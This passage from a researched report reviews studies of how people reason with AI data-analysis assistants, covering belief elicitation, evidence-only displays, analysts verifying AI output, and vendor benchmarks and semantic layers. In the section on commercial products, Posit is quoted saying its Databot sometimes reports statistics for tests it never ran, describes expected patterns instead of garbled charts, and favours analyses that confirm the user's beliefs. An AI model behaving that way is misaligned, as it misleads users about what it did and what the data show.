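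1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.5% per category, the chance of any false finding drops to about 4.9%, but real effects also become harder to detect.

The correction requires counting the tests, which is hard when someone is browsing charts. Every look at a chart is an informal test, because the manager would have noticed anything striking. An assistant can count the queries it ran, but not the bars that the manager compared. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues in which up to 60% of the insights people drew from visual analysis were false. Zgraggen's team could correct for the extra comparisons only by going through people's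 clicks and eye movements by hand afterwards.

Scientists often deal with this problem by publishing their hypotheses before they collect data. Belief elicitation is a quick, informal version of this. A fall in furniture returns is stronger evidence of a real change if the manager predicted it than if the manager noticed it only after scanning ten categories, since one of the ten could easily stand out by chance.

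### Predicting a chart before seeing it

Koonchanok and colleagues tested this on 80 online workers, who each answered 16 questions, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time. Half began by tilting a trend line to show the relationship they expected and moving a slider to show how uncertain they were. The screen then showed imaginary data points that fitted these settings and changed five times a second, so people could see what their belief implied. Next, they saw a scatterplot of "real" data beside their prediction, said whether the data seemed reliable, set the trend line again and described the true relationship in their own words. The other half set the trend line only after seeing the scatterplot.

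The researchers generated the data from known models, so they could mark the answers right or wrong. Half of the questions used data with no underlying relationship. Most scatterplots contained only nine points, and six of the 16 were spurious, meaning the pattern in the sample clearly differed from the model behind it.

People who predicted first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who didn't. Of the relationships they claimed to have found, 47.2% didn't exist, compared with 53.5% for the other group. Predicting first added almost no time, since both groups took about 53 minutes.

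The team had expected predicting first to help most with spurious samples, but found no evidence of this. People who predicted first also did better with reliable samples, so they may have thought harder about all the data rather than become better at recognising noise.

In a second experiment, all 120 participants predicted first. One group then saw the points far from their prediction highlighted in red, a second saw a shaded band where new data would probably fall, and a third saw the plain scatterplot. The three groups were about equally accurate, and 45 to 47% of their discoveries were false. Pointing out the counterevidence therefore had no clear benefit for people who had already stated a belief, but the experiment didn't test it on people who hadn't.

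The main weakness of this evidence is how the researchers decided what was true. They asked 40 other workers what they believed about each question and set the models to match those beliefs. Someone who ignored the scatterplot and trusted common sense would often have been right, which favours any step that reminds people of what they already think. Koonchanok and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the study with facts that contradict common belief. The retailer's manager and the whole sales team may wrongly believe that returns fell because the products improved.

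Other studies that record beliefs first don't show whether asking first makes a difference, because they usually ask every participant. The *Agentic Path Maps* experiment did this, as did *Trust Your Gut* (2024), in which 222 people predicted relationships and then saw scatterplots, bar charts or icon arrays. There is some evidence on how to ask. *PriorWeaver* (2025), a paper on turning analysts' beliefs into statistical models, cites experiments in which people revealed more of their assumptions by sketching them than by describing them in words. An assistant could ask the manager to draw the expected line for monthly returns on an empty chart.

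### Working alone before using AI

Drawing a line takes a few seconds. A more demanding approach is to have people work on the whole problem before they get any help. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* with 393 people who played city council members. They had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if all lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability to work from, and wrote an essay to justify their decision.

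Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot with access to the documents during the first third of that time, during the last third, throughout, or not at all. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, with extra points for citing documents and judging their reliability, and deductions for made-up information and writing errors. One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer.

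| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

The effect of access depended on the time available, and this interaction was statistically significant. With 10 minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot did worst, and significantly worse than those who had it from the start. Of those who had to wait, 38% described using it little or not at all. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no two of the four groups differed significantly in essay score. Late access also produced no better scores than having no chatbot.

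With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote significantly less one-sided essays than those who never had it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. If every argument supported one side or the other, the averages imply about 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side with late access and 0.4 with no chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour, which the chatbot had also listed. Constant access also reduced one-sidedness, but those essays tended to contain fewer arguments overall, and the same calculation gives only about 0.5 for the less favoured side.

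A manager with ten minutes before a meeting should therefore probably get the answer immediately. With more time, the manager could form a view first and then ask the assistant what that view leaves out. But the experiment varied when people could use the chatbot, and didn't require anyone to record a view first. It also scored arguments, so it can't show who made the better decision for the city.

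### Evidence without a recommendation

In the second design, the assistant never says which hypothesis it favours. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. (As with provocations and forcing functions, what people prefer may not be what helps them most.)

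Miller argues that the explanations in current AI tools serve the wrong purpose. They help the user judge whether the AI's recommendation is sound, but a user who rejects it gets no help with the other options. People who want to explain a surprising event usually think of several hypotheses, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the best one for now. Evaluative AI supports that process and lets the user decide which hypotheses to examine. It can still shorten the list. In Miller's example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the screen highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven and shows the evidence for and against the one the doctor selects.

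Presenting evidence without a recommendation suits candidate explanations better than most of the features covered so far. If a manager asks why returns dropped, the assistant might report that the drop began in the week the policy changed, which supports the policy as the cause. It might add that returns fell just as much for products the policy doesn't cover, which counts against that explanation. It might also report that the warehouse has an unusual number of unopened parcels. The manager could then weigh these three facts, and the obvious next step would be to open the parcels.

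Miller recommends the approach for decisions that are fairly important, infrequent and not urgent, where a person is accountable for the result. A routine request for last week's sales doesn't qualify. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach will probably take more mental effort.

### Why two tests of evaluative AI disagree

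Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people online to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told the prediction or which price band the evidence referred to. The third group, called the evaluative group, could choose any of the three bands from a menu and see the evidence for and against it.

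The display used a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | other hypotheses)]

If 60% of expensive houses have two fireplaces, compared with 20% of other houses, the weight of two fireplaces for "high price" is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the three bands are equally common, the AI predicts the one with the highest total weight. Users who compare the charts carefully can therefore work out what the AI would have recommended.

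| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others. This score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, so someone who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The score improves when people are less confident in their wrong answers as well as when they get more right, so the evaluative group may not have judged more houses correctly.

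In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that someone earned more than the median income. The evaluative group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score was 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for those without AI, but scores did not differ significantly across the five groups. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

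| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Three price bands | Above or below the median |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 |
| Share of cases the AI got right | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence at the start | Visible for one price band | Hidden until the user clicked |
| Format of the evidence | Bar charts | Bar charts and text |
| Bonus | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on accuracy |
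| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The most important difference may be how often the AI was right. In the house-price study, replacing the recommendation with evidence for every band reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points, but also reduced agreement with right ones by 6.6 points. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, these effects would cancel out when the AI was right in about 76% of cases (20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6)). Above that, people would decide better when to agree with the AI if they saw its recommendation. Kornowicz's AI was right in 75% of cases, so on this rough calculation neither design should have had much of an advantage. People would probably adapt to a better AI, and the two tasks differ, so 76% isn't a general threshold. But if an analytics assistant picks the right explanation nine times out of ten, withholding it may do more harm than good.

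The number of options also matters. When there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so showing both sides adds little to an ordinary explanation. But in the house-price study, the evaluative group could see evidence about all three bands, while the recommendation group saw it for only one. The extra evidence may have helped more than withholding the recommendation did, but Le and colleagues had no group that saw both the recommendation and all the evidence, which would have tested this.

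Limited use of the evidence, which Kornowicz also blames for the result, explains only part of it at most. Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 opened both sides in every round, though usually within seconds, which could mean they only skimmed the text. But people who saw the same evidence automatically scored 0.185, which also wasn't significantly better than working without AI. The larger bonus didn't produce a clear benefit either. With only four judgements per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

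Evidence can also mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. The evaluative group referred to the evidence more often than the others, and some of them noticed when it was equally strong for two price bands. But for one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence favoured the medium band, and everyone in the group chose it. Similarly, if a returns system stopped recording some returns, an assistant using its data could present the apparent drop as strong evidence that customers were happier.

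### Later tests

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included the combination that the house-price study lacked. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI, and the others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one group saw evidence without a recommendation, and three saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the evidence were slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

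Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they said yes. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from the willingness to say yes (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts each share into standard deviations. For example, a manager who accepts 60% of true explanations and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. A colleague who accepts 80% of true ones and 40% of false ones has the same d′, but a c of −0.29. If half of the explanations are true, both are right 70% of the time, but the colleague accepts twice as many false ones.

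All three kinds of recommendation lowered c, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI. The tool for exploring alternatives didn't prevent the shift, and with evidence alone the drop was 0.09 and not significant. This suggests that the recommendation itself caused the shift. Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias", but it isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, and those who became more willing were no less accurate overall. Whether the shift matters in business depends on the cost of each mistake. A manager who wrongly concludes that demand is falling may order too little stock, while one who is too cautious may miss a real fall and order too much.

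*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical care, is less favourable to withholding recommendations. An AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly change experts' diagnostic accuracy, but adding recommendations to the summary improved their decisions compared with no AI. The researchers suggest that a recommendation can challenge an expert who has already settled on something else, whereas an expert given only a summary can search it for support. Similarly, a manager who is sure that the products improved might learn more from "The policy change is the most likely cause" than from a balanced list of possible causes.

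### Whether a recorded view becomes entrenched

Asking for the user's view first carries the same risk. People who predicted first in the experiment by Koonchanok and colleagues were less inclined to trust the large samples of 40 points, although these were the most reliable data they saw. One participant wrote, "I think that the sample is wrong in some sense." Each person saw only two large samples, so this evidence is limited. The second experiment included more large samples, but everyone predicted first, so it couldn't show whether predicting had caused the distrust. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, analysts who specified hypotheses looked at fewer charts and reported fewer observations.

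In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. When the AI disagreed, people switched 43% of the time. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch, with an estimated drop of 18% for each doubling of the time. The researchers didn't assign thinking times, so something else could explain the link, such as careful people being more sceptical of AI. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people kept their first answer about half the time.

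Experts may be especially prone to this. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgement first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the advice was more accurate. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026) found that how people interpret a chart depends on how strong their beliefs about the cause are relative to the pattern in the data. Someone with a firm explanation for the drop in returns may therefore see support for it in a chart that doesn't convince a colleague.

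A separate problem arises when the assistant agrees with the user's first view. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. In a case where the AI agreed with everyone, most people also missed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in an explanation. A manager who predicts that revenue fell and then reads "Revenue fell 4%" will probably take this as confirmation and never find out that the figure excludes returns. The assistant may need to show the net figure most prominently when the manager's prediction appears to be right.

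Forming an early view can help if people then test it. Miller cites Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. An assistant could encourage this by asking two quick questions before it shows any data: "What do you expect?" and "What would you see if you were wrong?" The second question applies the advice to consider the opposite and gives the manager something specific to look for.

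None of these experiments tested that pair of questions. A useful trial would randomly assign managers to answer both questions, only the first, or neither, and would include many cases where the obvious explanation is false. It should also record how often managers check the evidence they named, because a manager can describe a good test without running it.

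## Evidence from workplaces and commercial products

The experiments so far mostly gave people unfamiliar data and an hour or two to work on it. Studies of analysts, consultants and other professionals are closer to real working conditions. Professionals do check an AI's work, and they often take up an alternative when someone suggests it at the right moment, but a plausible explanation can mislead them too. The companies that sell analytics assistants mainly publish figures on how often their answers are right. Many of these companies prefer to settle a customer's definitions in advance, so that the assistant has fewer assumptions to make and show.

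### How analysts check an AI's work

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, asked 22 employees of a large software company to check analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The group included program managers, software engineers and a finance manager, and more than half knew at most the basics of programming. In the scenario, an intern had asked the AI a question and wasn't sure about the answer. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data, the result and the tables in between. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error that the AI had actually made. In one, it had counted how many units customers returned when the question was how many different products they returned.

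In 41 of the 52 checks that Gu and colleagues observed, analysts began by reading what the AI had done, and they often turned to the data once something looked wrong. Many of their tests were quick. One analyst wanted to see whether a set of percentages added up to 100, and another thought 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". A sales manager could do this kind of check without reading SQL.

The checks were far from perfect. Analysts checked a correct analysis 13 times and a faulty one 39 times. The published counts imply that in at least nine of those 39 checks, the researchers did not record the analyst noticing a problem. Analysts also raised a concern about a correct analysis at least four times, though they did not necessarily reject the answer. They knew that the AI might be wrong and had just practised on an example with an error in it, so someone who reads an answer five minutes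 before a meeting will probably check less.

Two analysts reached the wrong conclusion because they relied on the AI's account of its method. One of them looked through the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and accepted the result when it matched. The match was inevitable because the explanation and the result contained the same mistake. A useful expectation has to come from a source other than the AI, such as last year's figure or a prediction the user made before reading the AI's output.

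Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI had clearly stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it took the column "2021" to hold each hotel's rank in that year. The column was a yes-or-no flag, and two analysts spotted the misreading from the explanation. This is only weak evidence for displaying assumptions, because the researchers didn't control which analyses listed them, and the errors in those analyses may have been easier to find. The study also can't show how analysts would treat a defensible choice they disagreed with, because each error was a definite mistake.

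### When analysts take up a suggestion

In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), analysts did the work themselves while an assistant suggested alternatives. The 13 participants, who all rated their statistics and programming skills highly, had about 75 minutes to analyse the football data that Silberzahn and colleagues had given to 29 teams. The researchers told them that a league would use the result to decide whether to pay for bias training, and that their decisions had to hold up under other assumptions.

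Suggestions appeared in a panel beside the participant's code. One was to add players' ages to the analysis, using the birthdays in the data, and it included an explanation of why age might affect red cards and the code to add it. A researcher in another room chose and timed the suggestions, using a prepared list and text from ChatGPT, while participants thought software was producing them. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, let the team test a better assistant than anyone could build at the time.

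Each participant saw about 12 suggestions, about ten of them on how to plan the analysis. Gu and colleagues counted 91 planning suggestions that participants could have built into their work, and participants used 47 (52%). Twelve of the 13 participants said the assistant had raised ideas they hadn't considered. In the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment, by contrast, only six of 48 people named a specific alternative when asked what they would do next. The two groups had different skills and tasks, but together the results suggest that people find it much easier to adopt an alternative than to think of one.

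Participants were most open to suggestions that differed only slightly from what they were already doing. The participant who added age while working on statistical models said that the idea of using birthdays "didn't hit me at that moment", before the suggestion appeared. Participants tended to ignore the panel when they were absorbed in another step. Nine of the 13 thought that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at a different time. Eight liked suggestions that matched their existing plans, so some of the 47 adoptions were probably of ideas that participants would have had anyway.

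Timing should matter for the retailer's manager too. The manager is most likely to pay attention to a note about returns while looking at the revenue figure. If the note appears after the manager has started writing an email about the winter stock, it will probably seem like an interruption, however important it is.

Adopting a suggestion doesn't always show critical engagement. One participant said the assistant had "made me this clicking machine" and called autopilot "a welcome path". This person had rated their statistical knowledge at five out of five, yet couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar method was appropriate and found the explanation "very convincing". Another participant noticed that a suggestion wrongly described a p-value of 0.15 as significant. Gu and colleagues didn't grade the finished analyses, so the study doesn't show whether the 47 changes improved them. An analyst who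 adds age to a model without comparing the results to those of the original model has only replaced one analysis with another.

### Returning to an analysis a week later

People at work often have to return to an analysis and explain it to someone else. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) asked ten people who work with data to revisit one of their own AI conversations from at least a week earlier. The participants summarised it for a non-technical executive and for a technical analyst, using a prototype that let them filter the conversation and move between an overview and the details. Two of the three researchers work at Tableau.

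Participants had to work out how far they had got, find particular results and decide which parts still mattered. Some used a chart's appearance to help them remember. When they wrote their summaries, they manually added context for the audience and details of how the analysis had been done. They were happy for the AI to adjust the tone and length, but wanted to choose the main message themselves.

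Reddy's concern about hidden filters therefore also applies when users copy answers out of the original conversation. A manager may read "gross sales, compared with the second quarter" beside an answer, then paste only "revenue fell 4%" into a report. The executive who reads the report can't see those assumptions, let alone question them. An assistant could reduce this risk by attaching the definition and comparison period to any figure or chart that the user copies. The study had ten participants and no comparison system, so it can't show whether the manager would keep such a label or whether it would change what the executive decides.

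### What workers report and what consultants do

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. The workers reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many described a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

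A survey like this can cover hundreds of real tasks that no laboratory would reproduce, and people can explain well why they skipped a check. But it can't establish that confidence in the AI caused them to skip it, because people may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where checking was least worthwhile. People also can't report errors they never noticed. If the retailer's manager accepts the 4% fall without learning that other readings exist, a questionnaire might record the task as quick and successful.

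Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. They gave about half of the consultants a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. These consultants had to recommend which of a clothing company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but the interviews contained details that changed how to interpret it.

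Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. About 70% of those who could use GPT-4 did, and about 60% of those who had also received a short training in how to use it. Most consultants could evidently solve the case on their own, so overreliance is the most likely reason for the drop. A current model would probably get this case right, and the percentages don't show how often today's assistants mislead people. But an assistant can still lack information that its user has. The retailer's manager, for example, may know about the unopened parcels in the warehouse, while the assistant sees only the returns table.

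The consultants used an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment shows that business professionals have the problem but doesn't test any of the proposed remedies. The consultants' task also had one right answer, unlike most of the retailer's questions.

### What commercial products show

Many products let users see how an answer was produced. In 2025, Databricks' Genie could show the SQL it had written, and it marked answers as trusted when they came from queries that the customer's own analysts had approved. ThoughtSpot's assistant displayed its interpretation of the question as a row of search terms that the user could edit. Power BI's Copilot had a panel that described the fields and filters behind an answer. Tableau Pulse worked from metrics that the customer had defined in advance. Genie and some of its competitors can also ask clarifying questions.

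These features deal mostly with interpretations and analytic choices. An approved query is useful reassurance, but a "trusted" label could also discourage users from checking the answer. The 4% fall in gross sales could come from a correct, approved query and still be the wrong figure for the manager's decision.

Some products show the most detail to someone other than the person who asked. Datadog gives a company's data team a log of users' questions, the assistant's answers, and the reasoning and definitions behind each answer. An expert reading this log may recognise a bad assumption that a sales manager would miss, and can correct it for everyone, but the manager may already have acted on the answer. The example on Datadog's page moves from an ambiguous business question to a single root cause, a slow piece of software whose slowness coincides with a change in revenue. A price rise in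 the same week could have had the same effect, but a user would not find out unless the assistant looked for a second explanation or showed one on the screen.

Posit's *Databot is not a flotation device* warns users about the company's own AI tool for exploring data. Joe Cheng, Posit's chief technology officer, calls Databot both the most exciting and "the most dangerous" software he has worked on. According to Posit, Databot sometimes reports statistics for tests that it never ran. It usually fails to detect when its code has produced a garbled chart, and tends to describe the expected pattern instead. It may also favour an analysis that supports what the user already believes. Posit advises that users need knowledge of the subject, statistical training and the ability to read code.

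These are examples from Posit's own experience, not measured rates, but the company has little reason to exaggerate them. The page lists faults that users can look for, but spotting them is a lot to expect of a sales manager. Someone who reads the page once before installing the software will also have to remember it months later, when a chart seems to confirm a theory they favour.

### What vendors measure

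Vendors usually evaluate their assistants by accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a data agent for business customers, based on one it had built for its own staff, without publishing a benchmark. Databricks released a benchmark for its own product the same week. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, suggests that buyers should weigh this gap. In a benchmark by the database company ClickHouse, the best model answered 76.6% of 201 questions correctly. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic's assistant handles about 95% of the company's internal analytics queries with roughly 95% accuracy, up from below 21% in its first version.

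Even if an assistant is 95% accurate, a manager who asks it 20 questions a month will get one wrong answer a month on average. That 5% error rate is well above the 0.85% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in Lijo's worked example. Accuracy figures also don't measure whether the manager notices the wrong answer or considers other explanations when an answer is right.

Some vendors doubt the benchmarks. dbt Labs' *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* concedes that current benchmarks, including the company's own, don't fully capture how agents perform in practice. Schmidt (2026) recalls in *Lessons learned from building AI analytics agents* that benchmark scores for Metabase's assistant rose while its quality seemed to get worse. Schmidt also gives "Why is revenue down?" as an example of an underspecified question. A benchmark with one correct answer per question can't easily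 include it.

Usage logs could help to fill this gap. ClickHouse's internal assistant handles around 100 messages on a typical weekday, in 30 to 60 conversations, or about two or three messages per conversation. That leaves little room for testing alternatives, though the first answer may have been enough, and some users may check the figures in another program. To learn more, a company would have to look at what users ask in their second message, because message counts don't distinguish a request to make a chart blue from a question about whether a figure is net of returns.

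Researchers at Microsoft and Tableau have studied how people use and question AI analyses, often with prototypes. To show that a commercial feature improves users' reasoning, a vendor would need to compare customers who have the feature with customers who get a plain answer.

### Settling the definitions in advance

Many vendors would rather remove the need for assumptions than display them. If a company agrees on one written definition of "net sales", the assistant doesn't have to guess and the manager doesn't have to check. Shared definitions address a problem that Anthropic (2026) describes, where companies that build simplified tables so that more staff can find their own answers tend to end up with overlapping tables and inconsistent definitions.

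A semantic layer can enforce the agreed definitions as well as record them. In the version sold by dbt Labs, the language model only chooses a metric and the ways to break it down, such as by region or month, and a fixed program writes the query. If the model chooses correctly, the query will follow the definition, and the same choice will give the same calculation every time. This would prevent much of the variation that Kolli and colleagues found when they repeated questions at Thumbtack. However, the layer can answer only questions that someone has prepared it for. Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* also recommends keeping each metric's filters and formulas in one place for every agent to reuse.

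*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. Sikaria's team collected 107 questions that people in the company had asked about marketing, sales and customers. The team put them to an agent more than 150 times, changing only the background information it received. One question was how much of the sales pipeline (the value of possible deals) a conference had influenced. With only the table definitions, the agent gave an answer that was 4.4 times too high, because it counted the same deals repeatedly and included deals that were already under way before the conference and people who had registered but never came.

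Table definitions alone gave 32% correct answers. Documentation, hand-written definitions and a formal map of the business raised this to 44% at most. The best results came from metric definitions that software had extracted from analysts' past queries and checked against the database, with which the agent got 83% right. Most of the gain was on questions that need a join, which means matching records from two or more tables. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

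| | Table definitions only | Metrics from past queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need a join (61) | 7 | 50 |
| Other questions (46) | 27 | 39 |
| All questions (107) | 34 | 89 |

The agent also scored higher when it received metric definitions in SQL (84%) than when it received the same logic in English (75%). SQL specifies exactly how to join the tables, which an English sentence can leave vague. English is probably better for displaying assumptions, however, because most managers can't read SQL. A company may need to keep both versions and make sure they agree.

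Sikaria has a likely commercial interest in the result. He has written for Atlan's blog as part of the company, and Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists an Atlan co-founder as the author of the newsletter that published the test. Atlan sells a layer of definitions and other business context for AI agents, and its *AI Agents for Data Analytics* promotes this product. Sikaria's result also seems to conflict with that of Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who found that a short written document raised accuracy by around 20 percentage points. The difference may come from the questions, since Sikaria's depended heavily on joins and unwritten rules. However, each result favours an approach close to what the testers' own company sells.

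The questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts, so the log of past queries may have contained some that were very close to the correct answers. Unless the team removed those queries, the 83% is a better guide to familiar questions than to new ones. Past queries can also contain mistakes. If analysts have for years forgotten to exclude cancelled orders, software that learns from their work could make that error part of an official definition.

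Even so, the improvement is far larger than any in the studies of clarifying questions, and it takes none of the manager's time. A company that hasn't agreed on its main metrics should probably do that before designing a panel of assumptions. Otherwise, every manager will be asked to settle questions that the finance department could answer once.

### What agreed definitions leave open

A question remains ambiguous when the user hasn't said which metric or comparison they want. Even when gross sales and net sales are both clearly defined, the assistant must still decide which one "revenue" means. The company could settle that too, but it can't sensibly fix one comparison period for every question, because a manager may want the second quarter one day and last year the next. This problem doesn't arise in Sikaria's test because each question has one right answer. The test also counts a refusal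 as a failure, so an agent that replied "It depends which deals you mean" would presumably have been marked wrong.

Agreed definitions settle more of the analytic choices, but may also hide them. If the retailer's finance department chooses one rule for booking returns, managers will not learn that the other rule reverses the direction of the change in net sales. Consistency matters more than that knowledge in a monthly report, but not in a decision about winter stock. The conference question has the same problem, because another company might reasonably count a deal that was already under way if the conference helped to close it.

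No definition of net sales can show why returns dropped, so candidate explanations remain almost entirely open. Better definitions could even make the first explanation that comes to mind more persuasive, since the figure behind it would be correct and everyone in the company would recognise it. Past queries might help a little. If an analyst once traced a similar drop to a backlog of unopened parcels, the assistant could suggest checking the warehouse again. But it would be offering only causes the company has already seen, and the manager would still have to think of a new one.
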